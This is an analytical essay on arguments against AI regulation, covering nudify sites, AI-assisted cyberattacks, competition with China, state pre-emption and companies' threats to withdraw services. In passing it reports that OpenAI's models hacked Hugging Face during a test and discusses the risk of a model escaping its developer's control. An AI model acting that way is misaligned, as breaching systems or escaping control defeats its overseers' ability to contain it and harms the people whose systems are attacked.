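In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, which had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or inaccessible in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. The number of closed sites doesn't measure how much use fell, because users can move to the sites that remain.

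Nudify sites depend heavily on ordinary companies. In July 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, examined 85 of them and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, while 54 let users sign in with a Google account. A rule requiring such companies to drop nudify sites would affect most of the market without the operators' cooperation, but it would need constant enforcement. Meta sued the company behind one nudify app, CrushAI, in June 2025, saying it had repeatedly evaded Meta's checks to advertise on Facebook and Instagram.

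Closing websites won't stop someone with the technical skill to run an open image model at home. But a teenager who wants a fake picture of a classmate is more likely to use whatever site is easiest to find. If casual users cause most of the harm, making the tools harder to find prevents much of it, even though a determined minority will still get access. Nobody has measured how much of the harm each group causes, so neither the claim that enforcement is useless nor the claim that it has substantially reduced the number of fake images can be tested.

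Lawmakers have since targeted suppliers more directly. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images and, since May 2026, has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU's 2026 amendment to its AI Act bans the systems that make them.

### Attacks with open or stolen models

Cyberattacks are the strongest evidence for the bad-actor argument. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) describes attackers using software that security testers had built to run AI agents against their clients' systems. The agency said attackers combined this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to a company's model without its permission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency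 seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

An attacker with a downloaded model doesn't have to follow anyone's terms of use. Open models don't need to match the best closed ones to be useful. An independent evaluation that Lawfare describes found that Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, competed with leading closed models on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That gap matters less if attackers rely on known weaknesses, and the NCSC said none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new.

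Resold access is different because it runs through the developer's own servers. The developer can cut resellers off by checking its customers and looking for accounts shared by hundreds of strangers. The effect of a rule requiring these checks would depend on how many attackers could switch to an open model. If 30% of attacks used resold access and two-thirds of those attackers switched, cutting off every reseller would prevent only 10% of attacks.

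The only chance to act on an open model comes before release, when the developer can still test its hacking ability and decide whether to publish it. A rule could require that test, but it would bind only developers within the lawmaker's jurisdiction, and models from other countries would remain available.

Rules can also protect the targets of attacks. Because the attackers use known weaknesses, an organisation that fixes its software promptly is safer whichever AI model they have. Requiring hospitals or power companies to install security updates would help even if attackers ignored the law.

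### Rules about what developers do themselves

Many AI rules govern what a lawful company does with its own system and have little to do with criminals. Under these rules, the company that causes the harm is also the one that has to comply.

| Rule | Whose conduct it governs | Does the bad-actor argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Laws against fraud and hacking | The wrongdoer | Criminals will disobey, but police need the law to act against them |
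| Duty to remove fake nude images | Platforms | Partly, since images can move to sites that ignore the law |
| SB 53's duty to plan for catastrophic misuse | Large developers, as suppliers | Partly, since attackers may use other models |
| SB 53's duty to report safety incidents | Large developers | No |
| The EU's rules for hiring software | Vendors and employers | No |

If hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants, the vendor and the employer may be breaking the rules, but both have offices and customers, so regulators can find and fine them. The same is true of a chatbot company whose product harms children. No criminal was involved when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test, and a rule on how developers contain their test models would have applied to the company that ran the test.

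SB 53 imposes both kinds of duty, because the catastrophic risks it covers include terrorists using a model to build a weapon and a model escaping its developer's control. A critic can reasonably argue that a terrorist will choose a model from a developer that SB 53 doesn't cover. That objection doesn't apply to a developer losing control of its own model, because that risk doesn't depend on whether anyone else complies.

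## The claim that foreign rivals will overtake regulated companies

A terrorist who misuses an AI model breaks the law. A Chinese company that ignores California's safety rules may break no law at all, because it operates under a different government. Opponents of AI regulation argue that such companies will overtake American ones if America restricts its own developers. For that to be a good reason to reject a rule, four things have to be true:

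1. Foreign developers face lighter rules.
2. The rule slows domestic developers enough to matter.
3. A lead in AI lasts long enough to be worth protecting.
4. The lead makes the country safer than the rule would.

In March 2025, when the White House sought ideas for an AI Action Plan, the largest developers all described AI as a race. OpenAI (2025) wrote that China's ruling party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It listed "regulatory arbitrage" among China's advantages, meaning that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year and asked for federal protection from state rules on the most advanced models. Its example of such rules was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

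Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also asked Washington to override such laws, arguing that a fragmented system "would slow the development of AI". Neither company estimated how large the slowdown would be. Google called a possible shortage of new energy supply "the core constraint" on building AI infrastructure in the near term, which suggests that state laws were a smaller problem.

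Both companies also wanted a good deal of government action. OpenAI asked for help building data centres and for coordinated bans on Chinese AI equipment, and it used the race to argue that developers should be free to train on copyrighted work. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that the companies didn't all want the same things. Anthropic told the White House that it supported American dominance in AI, but six months later it backed SB 53, a safety bill.

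*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) is the fullest reply to this claim. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI raises real security problems but concludes that loosening rules would not solve them, because leads in AI don't last long, good rules impose little burden and unsafe AI endangers everyone.

### China's own rules

China had binding rules for AI services before any American state had a broad AI law. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to register them with the government. Measures in force since August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to undergo security assessments and keep its output consistent with "core socialist values". Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata.

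China's approval rules can delay a product. Abiri cites research reporting that Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to wait about six months for approval to release its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. The process later got faster, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require no approval before release.

Abiri calls the idea of an unregulated Chinese industry largely a myth, but some of his evidence suggests that China has been lenient. China's final 2023 measures dropped a plan to license every service in advance and an unrealistic demand that output be accurate. Abiri also quotes the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage.

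The 2023 measures mainly concern content and apply only to services offered to the public, so a laboratory can train and test a model without going through them. None of the three sets of rules includes a duty like SB 53's to plan for catastrophic risks. The premise that rivals face lighter rules is therefore partly right, because China is more relaxed about those risks, though it is stricter about launching a chatbot.

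China could also agree to tighter limits. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details. In its own account, China said that AI should be "always under human control". Both statements are too vague to be evidence that either government would accept a limit on its own developers.

### How much rules slow developers down

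Abiri argues that well-designed rules can speed up innovation, but his evidence for this is weak. He cites a British scheme that lets financial companies test new products under supervision. Companies that completed its tests successfully attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but they were probably better companies to begin with. IBM cleared outside data for use 58% faster after adopting a set of standards, but industry wrote them and no law required them. He also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence on AI regulation, though the 57% who wanted regulatory clarity were talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

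His example from medicine is better. A 1992 reform let the US Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. The median time it took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before the reform to about 9.9 months in recent years. This suggests that the delay from an approval rule depends heavily on the regulator's staff and deadlines, though even the shorter review adds months of delay.

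Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm and cites the 2010 American banking law as an example. He goes too far when he calls the conflict between regulation and innovation "largely illusory". The GDPR reduced venture investment in European start-ups, even if the effect was smaller than critics said.

China itself is a more extreme case. In November 2020 its regulators blocked the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 they fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. That July they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company listed in New York. The same month, the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, and shares in TAL Education, one of the largest tutoring companies, fell about 70% in a day.

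A fall that large on the day the news broke is good evidence that investors blamed the government. The longer-term effect on investment is harder to measure. Venture funding in China also fell over the next few years, but during that time pandemic lockdowns and a property slump reduced confidence in the whole economy, and America was restricting investment in Chinese technology.

China's crackdown on its large technology companies shows that abrupt state action can do serious damage. But California debated its AI rules in public for two years and capped the fine in SB 53 at $1 million, so investors had far less reason to panic. The crackdown also did not push the Chinese companies out of AI. Zhang argues that officials used it partly to steer them towards AI and driverless cars. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Alibaba among the leading AI developers as of March 2026.

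### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence that leads are short comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The best American model's score was 9.3% higher than the best Chinese model's in January 2024 and 1.7% higher in February 2025. The gap has not kept closing since. Stanford HAI, which published those figures, now puts it at 0.4% in February 2025 and 2.7% in March 2026.

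These percentages are misleading, because Arena scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two scores matters. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39. The usual chess formula converts that into an expected share of votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

Voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the percentage gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing any votes.

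A gap measured in time is easier to interpret. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

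Other measures give longer gaps:

| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight and closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Best open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | Best open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

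The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, which suggests that public tests overstate their abilities. All these comparisons use released models, and American laboratories may have stronger ones that they haven't released.

So far, Chinese developers have followed closely without overtaking. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. OpenAI's warning can be turned into a forecast that the best Chinese model will pass the best American one by 2030 if state laws like SB 53 stay in force. It is too early to judge that forecast, which will have failed if America still leads in 2030. Even if China leads by then, someone would have to show that state laws were the reason.

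### What a three-month lead is worth

People can use a short lead to make a case for or against regulation. Abiri argues that it makes no sense to give up safeguards permanently for an advantage that disappears within months. OpenAI treats a narrow lead as a reason to avoid anything that might slow American companies, because a four-month delay would erase a three-month lead.

Which of them is right depends partly on how a rule slows developers. Suppose a rule delays every American release by 30 days, but research continues at the same speed. A 93-day lead over foreign rivals shrinks to 63 days and stays there. Now suppose a rule slows the research itself by 10%. American developers then lose about 36 days a year, and the lead is gone in roughly two and a half years. (If rivals learn partly by studying American models, slower American progress would slow them down too, and the lead would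 last longer.)

At worst, SB 53's paperwork should slightly delay each release, and the developer can keep using the model internally while it writes the report. A law that restricted experiments or capped computing power could slow the research itself, so the argument about foreign rivals is much stronger against that kind of rule.

America also has an advantage in computing power. It has received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022, compared with about 10% for China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But more chips don't guarantee a lasting lead. Abiri points out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed in 2024 despite a similar advantage, partly because developers found cheaper ways to train models.

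### Whether the lead makes a country safer

OpenAI argues for leading in AI because AI built on democratic principles should prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI". Abiri replies that racing without safeguards exposes everyone to the same dangers: cheap disinformation now, help with biological weapons within a few years, and later AI systems that nobody can control.

Whether regulation helps foreign rivals overtake American companies depends on the rule. Many AI rules don't make American models any weaker. A duty to tell job applicants that software screened them doesn't, and neither do most of the remedies Abiri proposes for disinformation, such as making platforms explain how they rank posts. Other rules help protect the American lead. A stolen model would end that lead faster than any paperwork would, and Abiri mentions a 2023 breach in which a hacker stole details of OpenAI's internal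 work. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure their unreleased models against theft.

The difficult cases are rules that really do slow the most capable models. Abiri underrates how valuable even a lead of a few months can be in these cases. If open-weight models reach a given level of hacking skill six or seven months after closed ones, software companies have that long to use the closed models to find and fix their own flaws. After that, criminals can download models with the same ability. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

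That argument for staying ahead works only if developers know what their models can do and warn the people at risk, and rules on testing and reporting can help with that. But Abiri is too confident when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" that companies will deploy systems they can't control. Nobody can test the general claim that a lead is worth more than safety rules, because the answer depends on the rule, the length of the lead and what people do with it.

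### Earlier races with China

Mark Zuckerberg made a version of this argument in April 2018, when he testified to the Senate about Facebook's privacy failures. He said companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that Americans needed room to innovate or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing, which Abiri cites, also called American technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

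Congress neither restricted face recognition nationally nor broke up Facebook, so Zuckerberg's predictions can't be tested. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law, then shut down its face recognition system anyway in 2021, citing public concern and unclear rules. China, which Zuckerberg had presented as the more permissive country, introduced national rules on face recognition in 2025.

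The wireless industry and the FCC made a similar argument about 5G mobile networks. In 2018 they said that America was racing China to build them and that cities were holding it back with high fees and slow permits for small antennas. That September the FCC limited the fees and gave cities 60 or 90 days to decide on most applications. It cited an estimate from Corning, which makes fibre-optic cable, that lower fees would lead to about $2.4 billion of extra investment.

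After the order took effect, American carriers launched 5G phone service in April 2019, about seven months before China's. China then built a much larger network, with more than three million 5G base stations by the end of 2023. Its carriers are state-owned and were following a government plan, which mattered much more than antenna fees in American cities. Overriding the cities may have helped American carriers build faster, but nobody knows by how much, because the order applied everywhere and left no comparison group. If winning the race meant building the larger network, the prediction that removing local limits would win it was wrong.

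## The claim that differing state laws are unworkable

The FCC's 5G order limited what cities could charge for antennas, and many AI companies want Congress to restrict state AI laws in a similar way. Industry calls the present mix of state laws a patchwork. The case for pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones, goes like this:

1. Many states pass laws on the same subject.
2. The laws conflict, or each adds its own cost.
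3. Companies launch products later or in fewer states.
4. One national law would cost less and protect people just as well.

Critics of differing state laws often cite the number of bills as evidence of a patchwork. The Computer and Communications Industry Association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) reports that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The association expects each state to pass two or three more a year, all conflicting with other states' laws, until AI adoption slows "to a crawl", but it doesn't name any two laws that conflict.

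### Laws that conflict, differ or repeat

Two state laws on one subject can be related in three ways, and a company's options depend on which it faces.

| Relation | Invented example | What a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | One state makes companies keep chat records for a year, and another makes them delete the records within a month | Treat each state's residents separately, if it can |
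| Difference | One state allows 60 days to report a breach, and another allows 30 | Report within 30 days everywhere |
| Repetition | Two states require the same safety report | Write it once and file it twice |

State laws make compliance impossible only when they conflict and a company can't separate its customers by state. CCIA describes such a case, in which colleagues in California and Texas need to use the same AI tool under contradictory rules. A company can obey laws that overlap or differ without conflicting, though it has to pay someone to read them all.

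### Fifty laws on data breaches

In 2002 California passed the first law requiring organisations to tell people when their personal data is stolen. The law drew national attention in 2005, when criminals got files from ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal information. ChoicePoint agreed to notify everyone affected only after 19 state attorneys general pressed it, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2005). The company used California's law as a guide and mailed more than 145,000 notices across the country, Claims Journal reported.

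That year 22 states passed their own data breach notice laws, according to Roll Call (2015). Alabama and South Dakota were the last states to pass one, in 2018. Congress has never passed a general breach notice law.

State data breach laws differ a good deal. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that at least 25 states required a company to give notice once it had reason to think a stranger had the data, while others required notice only if harm was likely. Maximum penalties ranged from $10,000 in Arizona to $500,000 in Florida. The law of the customer's home state applies, so an Oregon shop that loses Californians' data must follow California's law.

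Companies coped partly by following the strictest laws. A legal guide that Mondaq published in 2012 advised them to build their procedures around the laws of California and Massachusetts. Those laws conflict on one point, because California requires the letter to describe the breach in general terms and Massachusetts forbids it to describe the nature of the breach. Companies can comply with both by sending Massachusetts residents a different version.

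Breach notification laws seem to have a small effect on identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues used FTC complaints from 2002 to 2009, and differences in when states adopted the laws, to estimate that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2024) compared each state with a weighted mix of other states. It found that basic notice laws cut identity theft reports by about 3% to 5%, and laws that also required companies to notify a state regulator cut them by about 10%. Reports rose by about 5% where companies had to disclose even low-risk breaches, perhaps because people who get too many notices stop reading them.

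Not all studies find that breach notification laws help. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. The laws bring more breaches to light, which distorts the counts but doesn't explain why misuse didn't fall. Greenwood and Vaaler suggest that inconsistent state standards may be one reason the laws failed, and that a federal law might do better.

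Companies have operated under these laws for two decades, so the claim that differing laws are unworkable failed in this case. The laws surely cost more to follow than a single one would, but these studies measured identity theft, not companies' spending. Kesari needed the variation among states to tell which provisions worked, and he recommends that any federal law set a minimum and let states go further.

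### The trillion-dollar privacy forecast

General privacy laws came later and cover much more of what a company does with data. In 2022, ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* forecast that such state laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years.

ITIF counted the privacy restrictions in each state from 2003 to 2021 and compared them with the earnings of industries there, giving more weight to industries that rely on data. It estimated that each extra restriction went with a 0.39% fall in earnings. California's 2018 act added ten restrictions, and the state's private industries earned $1.19 trillion in 2020:

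10 × 0.39% × $1.19 trillion ≈ $46 billion a year

ITIF defended this figure by noting that California's consultants had estimated $55 billion. But the consultants estimated the initial cost of complying, while ITIF's figure is annual, so the similarity is a coincidence. The regression also controls for year, industry and the size of each state's economy, but not for lasting differences between states. If strict states were less profitable for some other reason, ITIF's method would attribute the difference to their privacy laws.

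To extend its California estimate to the whole country, ITIF assumed that all 50 states would pass privacy laws within 15 years, 32 of them in the first five, because breach laws had spread at that pace. The $98 billion is the cost in year five, so the first ten years would add up to a trillion dollars only if costs started close to that level.

ITIF's calculation adds up the cost of restrictions across states, so a law that Texas copied word for word from Virginia would add as much to the total as one that contradicted it. The total therefore doesn't isolate the cost of differences between state laws. ITIF also compared state laws with no privacy law at all, although it recommends a national law, which would have costs too. The same report cites ITIF's earlier estimate that strict national rules could cause $104 billion in market inefficiencies, about as much as the patchwork. Most of the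 saving from a national law would thus come from making it weaker, and ITIF wants a light law that doesn't limit how much data companies may collect.

Since then the laws have spread more slowly than ITIF assumed. By the end of 2025 about 20 states had general privacy laws, and no state added one that year. Most of the newer laws follow Virginia's model and largely overlap, while California's goes further. Nobody seems to have measured what companies spent complying with out-of-state laws, so the trillion-dollar forecast remains untested.

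### California's net neutrality law

Internet service seems harder to regulate state by state, since traffic constantly crosses state lines. When the FCC repealed the federal net neutrality rules, it also barred states from writing their own. California passed a law anyway in September 2018, and in October 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's ban on state rules.

The Justice Department and the providers' trade groups had sued California. The department dropped its case in February 2021, and a judge refused to block the law the same month. An appeals court upheld that decision in January 2022, and the trade groups dropped theirs in May.

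Providers kept selling broadband in California. AT&T made the clearest change. It had let mobile customers watch its own HBO Max service without using up their data allowance, but it ended the offer in March 2021, blaming California's law. It also ended the offer in other states because internet traffic crosses state borders.

AT&T customers outside California lost a free benefit because of a law their own legislators hadn't passed. Supporters of net neutrality would say those customers gained, since the offer favoured AT&T's video service over its rivals. The prediction that state rules would be unworkable was still wrong for net neutrality, but this was a fairly easy test because the states that acted mostly copied the FCC's 2015 rules.

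### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025). A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on federal taxes or spending is "merely incidental". The Institute for Law & AI thought the House version failed that test.

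Senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Democratic committee staff believed the condition put the whole $42 billion programme at risk, according to Axios (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In November House Republican leaders considered adding pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but it was not in the final bill.

President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In a legislative framework released on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group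 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Reports differ on how far the administration went. The same article mentions a Justice Department suit over Colorado's 2024 law, which the state replaced before any court ruled. But *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News in June 2026, found no sign that the White House had taken a state to court over its AI law or withheld money.

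States kept passing AI laws. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Associated Press. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill called SB 5, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. An Illinois bill that was awaiting the governor's signature in June drew on California's and New York's laws on advanced models and added a requirement for an independent audit. A developer can hire an auditor and still obey the California and New York laws, so the Illinois bill differs from them without conflicting.

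In July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not have affected state laws on companies that use AI or laws protecting children, which means many of the laws in the patchwork would have survived.

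Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an outline Trahan published on 19 November that changes this clause to floor pre-emption. Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. This would remove some of the repetition, but Illinois could still require its audit. Someone would also have to decide which laws are stronger. That is easy if two laws set different deadlines for reporting an incident, but much harder if one requires an audit and the other protects whistleblowers.

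### CCIA's $600 billion

CCIA published its estimate while Congress was considering the defence bill. It claimed that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off from 2026 to 2035, with $39 billion from cheaper contracts and $561 billion from extra tax.

CCIA's contract figure starts with the $1.3 trillion that the government might spend on consultants, lawyers and similar services over ten years. CCIA says AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, and assumes that pre-emption would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives 3%, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. This works only if another 20 workers in every 100 start using AI. If half of workers already use it, a 20% increase means ten more in every 100, and the saving is halved. CCIA gives no evidence for the 20% in either sense.

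The tax figure relies on Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon expects AI to make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. CCIA applied this to a projected economy of $44 trillion and assumed that the government would collect 17.3% of the gain:

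17.3% × 1.5% × $44 trillion ≈ $114 billion in 2035

Adding up the smaller amounts for earlier years gives $561 billion. But the 1.5% compares an economy that uses generative AI with one that doesn't, and Arnon's calculation doesn't account for state laws. CCIA labels the economy with AI "GDP With Federal Preemption" and subtracts the economy without AI from it. In effect, this assumes that AI will add nothing to American output for ten years if state laws stay.

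The amount pre-emption would raise depends on how much of the gain state laws would prevent. It would be about $56 billion if they prevented a tenth of the gain, and less than $6 billion if they prevented a hundredth. CCIA gives reasons why fragmented rules might slow adoption, such as delayed launches and higher insurance costs, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

Arnon's own figures show that the error is large. In what he calls very preliminary work, he estimates that AI as a whole reduces federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. CCIA attributes more than that to pre-emption alone.

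Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), the same economist had put the saving at up to $269 billion. His total then more than doubled because he switched to a different forecast of AI's benefits, without new evidence about state laws. According to Axios, Congress's budget office estimated that parts of the Senate's moratorium section would have only a small budgetary impact, though such estimates normally leave out effects on economic growth. CCIA's forecast can't be tested because Congress hasn't overridden the state laws, and its method gives no reason to believe it.

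### National rules, strong and weak

There is a better case for a national AI law than CCIA's estimate. The cost of reading 50 laws is mostly fixed, so it burdens small firms most. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting AI laws. The worry is reasonable, though the survey doesn't measure the actual cost.

AI models are also harder to adapt to each state than breach letters are. A developer can show Californians a different notice, but it can't afford to train a separate frontier model for each state. If one state required something in training that another prohibited, a company might have to abandon one of the markets. California's and New York's laws don't conflict in this way, since both mainly require plans and reports. A third argument is that when companies follow the strictest state everywhere, its legislators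 in effect make policy for people who can't vote them out.

These are reasons to have one good national law, but supporters of state laws reply that industry has often fought strong national rules too. Broadband providers opposed the FCC's 2015 rules, supported their repeal and then sued California for adopting its own. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a privacy bill that would have overridden most state privacy laws. The Chamber of Commerce opposed it, partly because it let people sue companies. California's leaders also opposed it, because it would have replaced their state's law.

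Breach notices led to a similar dispute. By July 2015 eight federal bills on data security and breach notices were pending, and all but one would have overridden state laws, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2015). Attorneys general from 47 states objected. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office told Congress that one of the bills would significantly weaken protection for the state's consumers. Many businesses wanted a single standard, but the states feared it would be a weak one. The federal CAN-SPAM Act had already overridden stricter state laws on spam.

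This history doesn't rebut the argument about cost, because duplicate laws cost a company the same whatever its motive. It is relevant to the last step of the argument, that a national law would protect people just as well. The Senate's 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without setting a national standard. In January 2026 a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market campaign group, proposed temporary pre-emption while Congress works on a lasting law. The temporary stage could last for decades, as the wait for a general federal privacy law already has.

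## The threat to leave or withdraw services

AT&T blamed California's net neutrality law when it ended its free video offer, but the choice was AT&T's own. Companies often announce such choices in advance, telling lawmakers that they will move away or stop offering a service if a rule passes. A warning like this is partly a forecast and partly a bargaining move. Unlike a trade group that forecasts a fall in venture investment, a company that forecasts its own departure can make the forecast come true. It can also change its mind if lawmakers give it what it wants.

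Warnings that a company will leave or withdraw services are hard to judge as predictions because most of them are conditional. If lawmakers soften the rule, the warning can't be tested, even though it may have had the effect the company wanted. The company also has a reason to sound more determined than it is, because it never has to act on a threat that works.

### What leaving means, and when to believe it

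Companies talk about leaving when they mean quite different things:

- **Moving the company** means relocating its headquarters or staff. This rarely escapes a technology law, since most of them apply to anyone who serves local customers.
- **Leaving a market** means turning those customers away. It does escape the law, at the price of all the revenue.
- **Withholding one product** gives up only that product's revenue.
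- **Delaying a launch** costs least, and may simply reflect the time a company needs to comply.

A threat to leave is more credible when the company would lose little by carrying it out, either because the market is small or because it can withdraw one product without damaging the others. A costly withdrawal can also be worthwhile if it avoids setting a precedent. For example, if a product earns $50 million a year in one country and a new rule would cost $20 million a year there, the company should stay if it considers only that country. But if five similar countries would copy the rule once the company accepted it, complying would cost $120 million a year across all six. Giving up the $50 million would then be cheaper, as long as leaving deterred the other countries.

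### Nine cases since 2014

The table covers well-known disputes in which a large technology company withdrew something, or publicly warned that it might, because of a particular rule.

| Company and place | Date | Rule | What the company threatened | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Spain | December 2014 | Compulsory fee for showing extracts of news | To close Google News | It closed the service, and reopened it after Spain let publishers make their own deals | 7½ years |
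| Uber and Lyft, Austin | May 2016 | Fingerprint checks on drivers | To stop operating | Both stopped, and returned when a Texas law overrode the city's | 1 year |
| Facebook, Australia | August 2020 | Payment for news | To block news | It blocked news in February 2021 and restored it after the government amended the law | About a week |
| Facebook (later Meta), EU | 2020 to 2023 | Limits on sending personal data to America | That it might be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram | It stayed, and a new EU–US data agreement took effect in July 2023 | No withdrawal |
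| Google, Australia | January 2021 | Payment for news | To withdraw its search engine | It stayed and signed deals with publishers | No withdrawal |
| OpenAI, EU | May 2023 | Draft AI Act | To stop operating if it couldn't comply | It retreated two days later | No withdrawal |
| Meta, Canada | June 2023 | Payment for news | To block news | It began the block in August 2023 | Over 3 years, and continuing |
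| Google, Canada | June 2023 | Payment for news | To remove links to Canadian news | It stayed in return for an exemption and a fixed payment | No withdrawal |
| Apple, UK | February 2025 | Secret order to keep access to stored data | Nothing in public that year | It withdrew an encryption feature | Over 21 months, and continuing |

The table includes only threats that drew press coverage, so the share that companies carried out cannot be generalized to all threats. It probably omits many of the most successful ones, in which a company privately told a minister that it would leave and the minister dropped the rule. It probably also omits private bluffs that ministers ignored.

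In five of the nine cases, a company withdrew a single product or feature, or left a single city. None of the companies left a whole country. Google News carried no advertising in Spain, and Austin had fewer than a million people. By contrast, Google's search engine in Australia brought in more than AU$4 billion a year, and Europe provided about a quarter of Meta's revenue.

Meta's warning that it might withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the EU was also barely a threat. It appeared in the company's 2022 annual report to investors, and American securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks. When newspapers reported it as an ultimatum, Meta published a statement denying that it was threatening to leave.

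Withdrawals hurt some of the people the rules were meant to help. The economists Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil estimated that closing Google News cut daily visits to Spanish news sites by 8% to 14%. In Austin, rivals including a local non-profit replaced Uber and Lyft. Voters there had kept the fingerprint rule by 56% to 44%, but the two companies later persuaded the state government to override it.

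### Paying for news in Australia and Canada

In January 2021 Google's managing director in Australia, Mel Silva, told a Senate committee that the proposed news law would leave the company "no real choice but to stop making Google Search available". Microsoft, which owns the rival search engine Bing, soon said it would be happy to stay. Within weeks Google had signed deals with Seven West Media and News Corp, two of the country's largest publishers.

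Facebook did block news, and also removed the pages of some health and emergency services. It restored access after the government amended the law, as GZERO Media's *Meta makes good on news blackout threat* recounts. The amendments required the government to consider a platform's existing deals before applying the law to it. The government never applied the law to either company, so the condition Google set never arose and its threat can't be tested. Publishers did get paid, but the payments depended on the companies' goodwill. Three years later Meta declined to renew its deals, according to Policy Options (2026), and by late 2025 the government was planning a tax to push large platforms to resume paying.

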